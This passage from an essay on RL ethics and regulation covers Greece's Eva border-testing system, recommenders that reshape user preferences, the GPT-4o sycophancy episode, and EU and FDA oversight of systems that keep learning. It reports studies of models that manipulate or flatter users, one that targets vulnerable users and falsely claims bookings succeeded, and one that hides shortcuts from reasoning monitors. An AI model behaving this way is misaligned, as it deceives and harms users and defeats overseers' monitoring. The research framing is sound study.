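To protect privacy, the designers worked with lawyers and epidemiologists to collect as little data as possible, a principle known as *data minimisation*. They left out occupation and medical history, though these might have improved the predictions. The remaining data could still identify someone. In Bastani and colleagues' example, if only one woman in her thirties arrives from the Maltese island of Gozo on a given day, anyone with the airline's passenger list can match her name to her test result. There was a good case for removing age and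 gender from Eva's data, since they added to this risk without improving the choice of whom to test. The government might have wanted to keep them to check for unfairness between men and women, but they would have been a poor guide because they described only one person per household.

**Exploratory tests.** The designers adjusted Eva so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days, roughly enough to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. For most of the season, about 40% of tests went to travellers who would not have been tested by a system that selected only for the highest estimated risk. Most of these travellers belonged to types with moderate risk estimates, not the lowest. The 500-test minimum is the practical remedy for the airport's mistake, and an auditor could check it from the test records alone.

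Ministers could easily have seen these tests as a waste, so the designers gave officials charts of each type's estimated infection rate and margin of error. The charts showed that a type with a moderate estimate and a wide margin might be much riskier than it looked. The designers also chose an algorithm that combines the estimate and the uncertainty into one risk score per type, and rejected alternatives that would have been harder to explain.

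**Country listings.** Eva allocated tests automatically, but the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided which countries to "grey-list". Travellers from a grey-listed country had to bring a recent negative test. Eva suggested candidates, usually when a country's estimated infection rate exceeded 0.5%, and officials listed ten countries that summer. They would not commit to a fixed cut-off because they wanted room to consider other factors.

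### What Eva achieved

In August and September, Eva processed about 41,830 forms a day, and Greece tested 16.7% of arriving households. The table shows how many infections other policies would have found with the same number of tests, as a percentage of the number Eva found. The designers estimated these figures by importance weighting, which is more trustworthy here than for sepsis because Eva picked people at random within each type.

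| Policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Based on each country's reported cases | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Based on reported deaths | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Based on the share of a country's tests that were positive | 79.7% | 87.1% |

Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer people travelled and Greece could test more of them. The table doesn't include a version of Eva without exploration, so it cannot show how much the exploratory tests contributed.

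The designers did not publish the number of infections, for privacy reasons. Eva selected about 5,300 people a day, so one or two positives per 1,000 would mean five to ten infections found daily. On those figures, random testing at peak season would have missed only two to five of them, though any one of those people could have started an outbreak.

These results come from people with a stake in them. Five of the nine authors sat on the government's taskforce, and a sixth was its unpaid adviser. A summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, repeats their figures but is not independent, because Bastani is a fellow there. Outsiders can examine the code and aggregated data, but to reproduce the exact results they need detailed records that only the Greek civil protection ministry can release.

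### Eva against the three definitions

Eva violated equal treatment by design, since it tested nearly everyone from the riskiest places and few people from the safest. It also violated equality of opportunity, because an infected traveller from a low-risk country was much more likely to get through undetected than one from a high-risk country. Even two travellers of the same type had different chances of being tested if they landed at different airports, because some airports had far more tests per arrival. Random testing at each entry point would have removed the differences between countries, but it would have cut the number of infections found at peak season by nearly half.

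Eva also broke the bandit rule. Its risk score was "optimistic", meaning that it rated types higher when their infection rates were uncertain, and Jabbari and colleagues point out that such strategies violate the rule. Eva could hardly have obeyed it, because k³ is about five million for 170 countries, and Eva selected fewer than half a million people all season while infection rates kept changing. The rule also compares options by their true rewards, as if everyone already knew them, so it ignores the value of the information gained from a test. That seems a defect in the rule when a disease can surge within a week.

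Whether Eva met the standard of equal long-run outcomes depends on whose outcomes count. For travellers, the outcome might be how often people from each country had to take a test over the season. For residents of Greece, it might be how many infections reached each island. The designers reported neither, so nobody can tell from their results whether an island with few tests was less well protected.

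### Burdens, benefits and objections

The definitions of Joseph, Liu and their colleagues suit loans and jobs, which people want. A COVID-19 test gave travellers useful information about their health, but those selected had to isolate for a day or two until the result came, and quarantine if it was positive. Unlike in lending, neglecting a group therefore spared its members a burden and put the people around them at risk.

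Country of origin would be a suspect ground for choosing employees, because it is closely tied to nationality and ethnicity. Using it at the border was easier to justify, because the risk of infection varied by place and Eva discarded old results, so they did not count against a country for long. Other European governments also sorted travellers by country, mostly using published statistics. Eva's designers found that such statistics were barely better than chance at showing which countries' travellers had high infection rates. Governments that select travellers by origin should at least use evidence about the travellers themselves.

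Selecting by place has a bad record in policing. Police record more crime in the districts they patrol more heavily, which can seem to justify still more patrols. *FairSense* (2025) simulated this feedback loop and found that better detection outside the hot spots matters for long-term fairness. Eva largely avoided the loop because it used the rate of positives per test, which does not rise just because a group receives more tests, and because its minimum level of testing kept data coming from everywhere else.

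A traveller from a place that looked safe, for example, could still object to spending a day in a hotel room, without having agreed to it, mainly to improve Eva's estimates. This complaint seems answerable in an emergency, because the burden was brief and Eva chose people at random within each type. It would be much stronger if the same people had to isolate on every trip.

Travellers from grey-listed countries had a better case for complaint. Tests were expensive and hard to get that summer, and the designers estimate that grey-listing cut arrivals from a country by 39% after a week. The burden probably fell hardest on people with little money, and on Greek hotels that depended on them. Officials also made the grey-listing decisions themselves, without a published cut-off. This left room for mercy or good sense, but made it harder to check whether they treated similar countries alike.

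### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service faces a similar choice when it selects tax returns to audit. It wants to find unpaid tax, but it also needs to estimate how much goes unpaid across the whole population, and it has long audited a random sample to do this. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2023), Peter Henderson and colleagues treated the two tasks as a single bandit problem. When tested on records of past random audits, their method recovered about as much money as ordinary approaches while keeping the population estimate unbiased.

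A tax audit benefits the person selected less than a COVID-19 test does, and it can last for months, so an exploratory audit needs a stronger justification. The choice of reward matters at least as much as exploration. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS's existing non-RL methods led it to audit Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not record race. They found that selecting returns by total underpaid tax would not have singled out Black taxpayers, but focusing on wrongly claimed tax credits did.

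## Autonomy and systems that change what people want

A recommendation can change what a viewer enjoys, much as a loan can change what a borrower is able to repay. Effects on people's tastes and beliefs raise a question of *autonomy*, a person's ability to live by preferences they have formed themselves. Consent gives only limited protection, because a system that changes what people want may also change whether they mind its influence.

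Suppose an app shows a user one item at each step and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The user clicks item A half the time, however often it appears. They have a 40% chance of clicking item B the first time they see it, but seeing it changes their tastes, and from then on they click it 80% of the time.

| Steps the system plans for | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
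| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

A system that looks one step ahead shows A, and a system that looks two or more steps ahead shows B. With a discount factor γ and no end date, B earns more whenever

$$0.4 + \frac{0.8\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, whenever } \gamma > 0.25$$

This threshold is low enough that even Taobao's product ranking, at 0.5, would exceed it. The app's designer set clicks as the objective and chose a longer horizon, which made changing the user the best way to get clicks, even though nobody had told the app to do that.

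A short horizon does not remove the problem. If the app happens to show B once while exploring, the user will then click B 80% of the time, so even a system that looks only one step ahead will keep showing it. Such a system exploits a change that has already happened, although it would not give up immediate reward to cause one.

Platforms have good reasons to plan further ahead, originally including the need to reduce clickbait. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest now rewards recommendations for what they lead to later, including deeper browsing and activity outside a person's established interests. In live tests, these rewards raised engagement and retention. Rewarding new interests means rewarding a change in what people want, although few users would feel wronged if recommendations led them to a new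 hobby such as gardening.

### A recommender that polarised its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a standard RL algorithm would find and use such an effect. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts, choosing every post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The researchers added a rule, based on studies of real social media users, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click posts from their own.

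With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It began with centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts, which the users, now more partisan, clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Its choices did not change the centrist user's tastes, and it showed that user centrist posts.

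Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so their experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm will use the effect if it exists, but not that real people respond this way. Repeated training led to the polarising policy even though it earned a similar number of clicks to a crude rule that chose sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most-clicked one. A company could therefore end up polarising its users for very little extra revenue.

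### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

*Influence* covers any effect on what people believe, want or do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates *persuasion*, which can work through reasons that people consciously evaluate, from *manipulation*, which exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, often covertly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds *coercion*, pressure that people know about but do not agree to.

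It is not always clear what counts as manipulation. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking give smokers no new information, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. A person can also manipulate with the truth, for example by listing recent plane crashes to someone they want to keep off a flight.

Some philosophers define manipulation as intentional, which means a recommender cannot manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. Carroll and colleagues respond with a weaker definition of intent, under which a system intends an effect if it behaves as though it were planning to use that effect to serve its objective. They stress that this definition does not imply that the system has a mind and does not excuse its designers.

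Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a more practical test, which compares the policy that training produced with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change people's preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the system exploits what they call *user tampering*. In the example above, if preferences could not change, B would stay at 40% and earn 2.0 clicks over five steps, compared with 2.5 for A, so the app would show A. The app actually shows B, so its choice depends on changing the user.

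This test identifies systems that gain by changing people, but some systems should change people. A maths tutor that picks exercises to improve a student's understanding would also fail the test. The tutor differs from the polarising recommender because the student asked for the change, knows about it and benefits from it.

It seems reasonable to call a policy manipulative in this limited sense, as long as people are still held responsible. Some philosophers hold that a person can be manipulative simply by pursuing an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. A company fits that description if it knows its recommender does better by changing users and keeps it running without finding out how it changes them.

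### Which preferences should count

To call a change harmful, someone has to choose which preferences to judge it by. Item B was a poor choice by the user's original tastes but an excellent one by their new tastes. The click rates would be the same whether B was a series on astronomy or a stream of betting tips.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, show how much it matters which preferences are used to judge recommendations. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, and some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to please. The researchers scored the same recommendations against the users' current preferences, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender.

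| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon (RL) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, and worst by the other two standards. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Training on all three scores reduced engagement by about 30%, a serious loss for a company that depends on it.

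The researchers chose a setting where changing users could increase the RL system's reward, so these numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect is on real platforms. Their method may be more useful. They trained a model to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender, using only records of what users had seen and chosen, and its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly. A platform could do this before launch, though it would first have to assume how choices reflect preferences.

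Each standard has a weakness. If we judge a system by what people wanted at the start, we treat any change in preferences as suspect. For example, if someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a feed tied to their old tastes will keep showing them what they used to like.

The preferences people would have developed without the system seem a fairer standard, but it is unclear what would have taken the system's place. It could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform, and each would give a different answer. People can also drift towards extreme views without an algorithm, and a system that kept them on that path would fully meet this standard.

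Asking people afterwards whether they approve of how a system changed them leaves room for personal growth. But if a feed has drawn someone into betting, they may well be glad of it, at least for a while, so the system can help produce the approval used to justify its influence.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that platforms ask people what they want both before and after their habits change. Facebook could ask how many hours someone wants to spend there next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. This looks like the most workable approach, because a change that people did not want beforehand and do not approve of afterwards is hard to justify. But it does not resolve the hard cases where the two answers conflict. It also relies on platforms to act on the answers even when doing so may cost them money.

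### Evidence from real platforms

Studies of real people have mostly found smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Some saw recommendations split evenly between the two sides, while others saw recommendations in which three out of four videos shared the slant of the one they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small, vulnerable group.

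During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. Those users were on the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why that experiment might have missed something. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on people's political views, as at Meta. Turning it on did. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were:

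- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The result for turning it on comes from 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, which only a minority of X users choose, so they may differ from other users. Still, the result makes it less safe to conclude that the algorithm never changed anything just because turning it off changes nothing.

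A feed can also conflict with people's values without changing them. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict slightly with them (−0.15). This may be because people reply to posts that annoy them, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The researchers have not yet tested that explanation causally.

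How prominently a feed shows hostile posts may matter more than its political balance. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that experiments changing a feed's ideological mix often have little effect, but one that moved hostile posts up or down on X had a measurable effect, at least at the height of the 2024 election.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of planning further ahead. They compare feeds, and the companies do not publish enough to show how far ahead each feed's algorithm plans. The evidence counts against claims of mass radicalisation, but the worry about long-horizon RL remains largely untested on real people.

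### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots provide a clearer case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models with RL on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

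The new model was noticeably more *sycophantic*: it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version over the next day or so.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the new feedback signal, so exactly how much it contributed is unknown.

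OpenAI's checks before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results, which included thumbs-up ratings. The company was therefore partly judging the model by the same kind of feedback that had trained it.

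OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These commitments are sensible, but outsiders cannot verify most of them.

Training for long-term satisfaction is a remedy that deserves more caution. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but a longer horizon also rewards a system for making its users easier to satisfy, as item B did.

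GPT-4o's later history shows how hard it is to judge a model by preferences alone. OpenAI withdrew it when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced its final removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to recreate it. They were attached to the ordinary version, not the one withdrawn in April. Their loyalty counts in the model's favour if the standard is what people endorse afterwards, but a critic would call it a dependence the model created.

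### Training on feedback from users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to claim that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed.

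In another version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from information about their character, and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Such targeting can increase total approval. Suppose honest advice pleases 70% of 980 ordinary users and 20% of 20 vulnerable ones, for 690 thumbs-up in total. If encouragement pleases 90% of the vulnerable users, giving it only to them raises the total to 704. The company's approval rating rises from 69.0% to 70.4%, but this average does not show the harm to the 20 vulnerable users.

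The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

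These users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The danger to real people depends on whether a few of them reward bad advice, which is easy to believe. It does not require a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two replies. Paid raters are a safer source of feedback because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and so can't tailor its tactics.

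Dropping the thumbs-up signal would not eliminate sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether sycophancy comes from human feedback or is already present in models trained only to predict text. It cites a comparison of 11 models that, in 48% of moral conflicts, endorsed whichever side the user took. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three behaviours separately: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. A deployer that tests for only one of these could miss the others.

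### What deployers owe, and what the law requires

For a social media platform, respect for autonomy might become this duty:

> The platform must keep a random sample of consenting new users on a feed that does not optimise engagement. Every three months, it must ask them and other new users the same questions about their interests, views and how much time they want to spend on the platform. If the main feed has changed people in ways they say they did not want, the platform must change the reward or the horizon within a month. It must report results separately for its heaviest users and for those who want to cut down.

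The sample must be new users because, as Gauthier and colleagues found, turning an algorithm off may not reveal what it has already done. The last sentence is included because an average would hide a group like Williams's 2%. There is still disagreement about how much unwanted change should trigger the duty, and measurement alone cannot settle it because of the baseline problem.

EU law covers parts of this duty:

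| What autonomy seems to require | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| No covert influence that harms people | Ban, if the harm is significant | Ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces |
| Measuring effects on users | No duty for video or news feeds | Yearly risk assessment, for very large platforms |
| Explaining what the feed favours | No | Main parameters, except for small platforms |
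| A feed that does not use profiling | No | Very large platforms only |

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

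The ban covers a system that has this effect even if that was not its objective, and according to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. This matters for RL because the designer may have rewarded only clicks. But people could still dispute whether the word "purposefully" covers a technique that a system learned by itself. The functional notion of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe may help courts decide this.

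The harm threshold excludes most of what this section describes. A chatbot that encouraged an addicted user to take drugs could well meet it, but a feed that slightly shifted the political priorities of even millions of people almost certainly would not. The Act's preamble does include harm that builds up over time, but proving such harm would take the long-term measurements that the Act does not require.

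A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Williams's chatbot picked out users who were gullible or too dependent on it, and neither trait is on that list.

The Digital Services Act requires less proof of harm, but it applies mainly to platforms that spread other people's content, so it fits feeds better than chatbots. A platform can also comply with the Act's transparency rule by disclosing that it uses viewing history and predicted interest, without revealing how far ahead its system plans.

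Enforcement has concentrated on this law. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the platform's recommender system. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond to it.

In October 2025, an Amsterdam court enforced the right to a feed without profiling. In urgent proceedings, it ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose such a feed easily and to stop resetting their choice. The order protects people who want to leave an algorithmic feed, but if X's users are typical, many will keep following the accounts that feed led them to follow.

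## Human oversight of systems that keep learning

OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days because the update was a separate version and the company still had the previous one. When a system learns online, however, it changes without anyone releasing a new version. If a ride-hailing company's dispatch system retrains every night, the policy that a regulator examined in January is about 180 versions out of date by July, and nobody outside the company has examined the policy in use.

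Regulators can approve one fixed policy and require new approval for every change, or they can approve a learning process with limits on the policies it may produce.

### A fixed version or a learning process

Approving fixed versions ensures that test results apply to the system people will actually encounter. If a hospital trial finds that version 12 of a dosing policy is safe, patients can be treated with that same version, and if any are harmed later, investigators know which policy was in use. But a fixed policy can also perform worse over time as patients, drugs and road layouts change. If every change needs months of review, developers will save up their corrections and leave known faults in place.

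Approving the learning process, rather than each policy it produces, lets the developer fix faults quickly. Reviewers examine how the system learns, usually by running it in many simulated settings, and then rely on limits that apply regardless of what it learns. But most of the policies they are approving do not exist yet, and the limits cover only harms that someone anticipated.

Any limit on how much accuracy a system may lose has to be measured from the version the regulator approved. Suppose a regulator instead lets each weekly update lower a diagnostic system's accuracy by up to half a percentage point from the week before. Every update could pass for a year while accuracy fell by 26 points. The limit also has to apply to each patient group separately, because a 20-point fall for 5% of patients lowers the average by only one point.

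Process approval seems right where each mistake is small and reversible and the developer can check every new version automatically. A policy that sets drug doses in intensive care meets neither condition, so the delay is worth accepting there.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, approval covers a fixed version of a system, with an exception for planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. Recital 128 gives changes to the operating system or software architecture as examples.

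The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The final text of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change this rule or the definition.

The dispatch system's provider might declare that the policy will retrain nightly on trip records, will choose only among drivers within ten minutes of the passenger, and will revert to an earlier version if any group of drivers earns 5% less than it did at the assessment. Nightly retraining within those limits would need no new assessment, but giving the policy access to drivers' private messages probably would.

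Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including those that manage workers, carry out the assessment themselves. The provider therefore both sets and judges the limits, and it benefits from wide ones. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for providers. It adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a provider cannot simply declare that any change is allowed. An outside body assesses medical devices of the kind discussed earlier. The amendment gives AI systems that "learn from their environment" their own code in the list of technologies for which such bodies must show competence.

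It remains unclear how routine changes should be classified. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications, and the software's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. Neither change adds a function, but either could affect who gets a job. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line.

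Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. The airport that stopped testing southerners had this problem, and a guaranteed minimum of exploratory tests, like Eva's, would be one way to comply. However, Recital 128 describes continued learning as adapting "automatically", so the duty may not cover a system that engineers retrain by hand every six weeks, even if its feedback is just as strong.

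Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list the changes the provider determined in advance. A deployer should therefore check the system's behaviour against that list and tell the provider if the policy changes in a way the list doesn't cover. If the change looks dangerous, the deployer must suspend use.

A planned update to one system can also make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first system's provider releases an update, within its declared plan, that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system's developers had tuned it to the old ratings, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The European Commission's *Recital 155* calls for providers' monitoring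 to cover interactions with other systems where relevant. The hospital should still retest the alarms before accepting the update, because it knows which systems it has connected and the provider may not.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk;
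- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. The retailer has probably become a provider and would need a new conformity assessment.

For an RL system, the changes most likely to have this effect are a new reward, new actions or a new use. Adjusting the reward weights within a range the provider assessed should not. The outcome is less clear if the deployer changes nothing itself, but learning from its data moves the policy past the declared limits. Article 25 applies to those who "make" a modification, and a company that only kept using the product could reasonably argue that it made none.

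The amendment helps deployers who turn a system into a high-risk one. The original provider must give them adequate technical documentation, tell them about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. It can now be fined for refusing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be made high-risk, so a deployer should read the terms before repurposing a system.

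### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the learning process more openly. Congress gave it the power to accept *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes and assesses their benefits and risks. It also explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

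| | EU AI Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the limits | Provider | Manufacturer |
| Who reviews them before use | An outside body for many medical devices; the provider itself for most Annex III systems | The FDA |
| What a change outside the limits requires | A new conformity assessment, if the change is substantial | Usually a new application |
| What a hospital must do | Follow instructions, assign oversight, monitor, keep logs, suspend if necessary | The plan adds no duties; general device rules require reports of deaths and serious injuries |

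The FDA expects manufacturers to propose specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could propose to "retrain on scans from new hospitals and release only if sensitivity stays above 90%", but not to "keep improving the policy". The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes, but a system that tries new actions on patients and updates overnight would have to run every test in its plan without waiting for a person.

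American hospitals get less from these rules than European hospitals do, because the rules don't require them to have anyone watch the system. To make up for this, a hospital can ask in its contract for the authorised plan, notice of each update and the right to postpone updates.

### Oralytics

The protocol for the toothbrushing trial included the learning algorithm, so approving the protocol meant approving a process. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the design decisions a "one-way door", because changing the protocol of a registered trial after it starts would undermine the trial's validity. The policy still changed every week, so one approved protocol produced roughly 40 policies in about ten months.

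The algorithm could choose only whether to send a prompt, and its reward was based on how long people brushed their teeth. The designers had little evidence for choosing an algorithm. Their earlier data covered 32 people over 28 days, none of whom had received prompts, so experts had to suggest how large the effect of a prompt might be. The team used the data and the experts' guesses to build several simulated populations, including some whose responses changed over time, and ran the candidate algorithms on each. They proposed judging candidates by both the average result and the 25th percentile, which would reveal whether an algorithm worked well for most people but poorly for the rest.

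Trella and colleagues also required the algorithm to run without constant human attention, so software did the routine monitoring. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives this monitoring two aims, to safeguard participants and to keep the data fit for later analysis. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* sorts possible faults into red, yellow and green by severity. It pairs the monitoring with *fallback methods*, procedures that the team sets in advance and the system carries out when something breaks. For instance, if a weekly update failed, the system could continue with the previous week's policy.

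In Oralytics and a second trial, the monitors caught mundane faults: programs running out of memory, databases timing out and failed connections to outside sources. The fallbacks ensured that participants still received treatment and kept incorrect data out of the analysis. The team believes that critical faults would have gone unnoticed without the monitors.

None of these reported faults was a policy that had learned to do something harmful, so the trial gives little evidence on whether the monitors would have caught one. The trial also cannot show that the prompts improved brushing, because every participant was in the group that received them. Trella and colleagues re-sampled the trial data to evaluate their design choices and planned a randomised trial for spring 2025. Oralytics is good evidence that a small team can keep an online learner running within its limits, at least when the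 worst it can do is send an unwelcome notification.

### What an overseer needs

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, spot anomalies, interpret and override their outputs, and stop them in a safe state. When a system keeps learning, its overseers need to be able to see how its policy currently behaves. They also need time to act, the authority to stop the system, and a safe state to return it to.

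A chart of the reward is a poor way to monitor the system, because the reward at the junction went up while pedestrians waited longer. Overseers can learn more by running the approved policy and the current one on the same thousand recorded situations and seeing where they disagree. With language models, they can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that penalising openly stated shortcuts in training made unstated ones more common.

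How soon the company can detect a problem depends on the gap between a change and the first figures that would reveal its effects. If the company retrains the dispatch policy nightly but calculates drivers' earnings once a month, a bad policy can go undetected for 30 days and affect the training data for 30 later versions. The company could first try each new version on 1% of trips. This would cut the harm to a hundredth, but the company would also collect evidence a hundred times more slowly, so a one-day trial could still miss a rare fault.

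Noticing a problem in time does not help if overseers lack the authority to stop the system. OpenAI, for example, launched the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. The person on duty should be able to stop the system without first proving that it is causing harm or asking the manager whose revenue depends on it.

"Stop" can also mean several things. Freezing the learning keeps the current policy running, which does not help if that policy is the problem. Restoring an earlier version works only if the deployer kept one and conditions have not changed too much since. Handing control to staff or an older rule works only if they are ready, and a ride-hailing company that has not used its old matching rule for three years should not assume that it still runs. Sending no prompt was nearly always safe in Oralytics, but switching off an adviser halfway through a treatment in intensive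 care could itself be dangerous.

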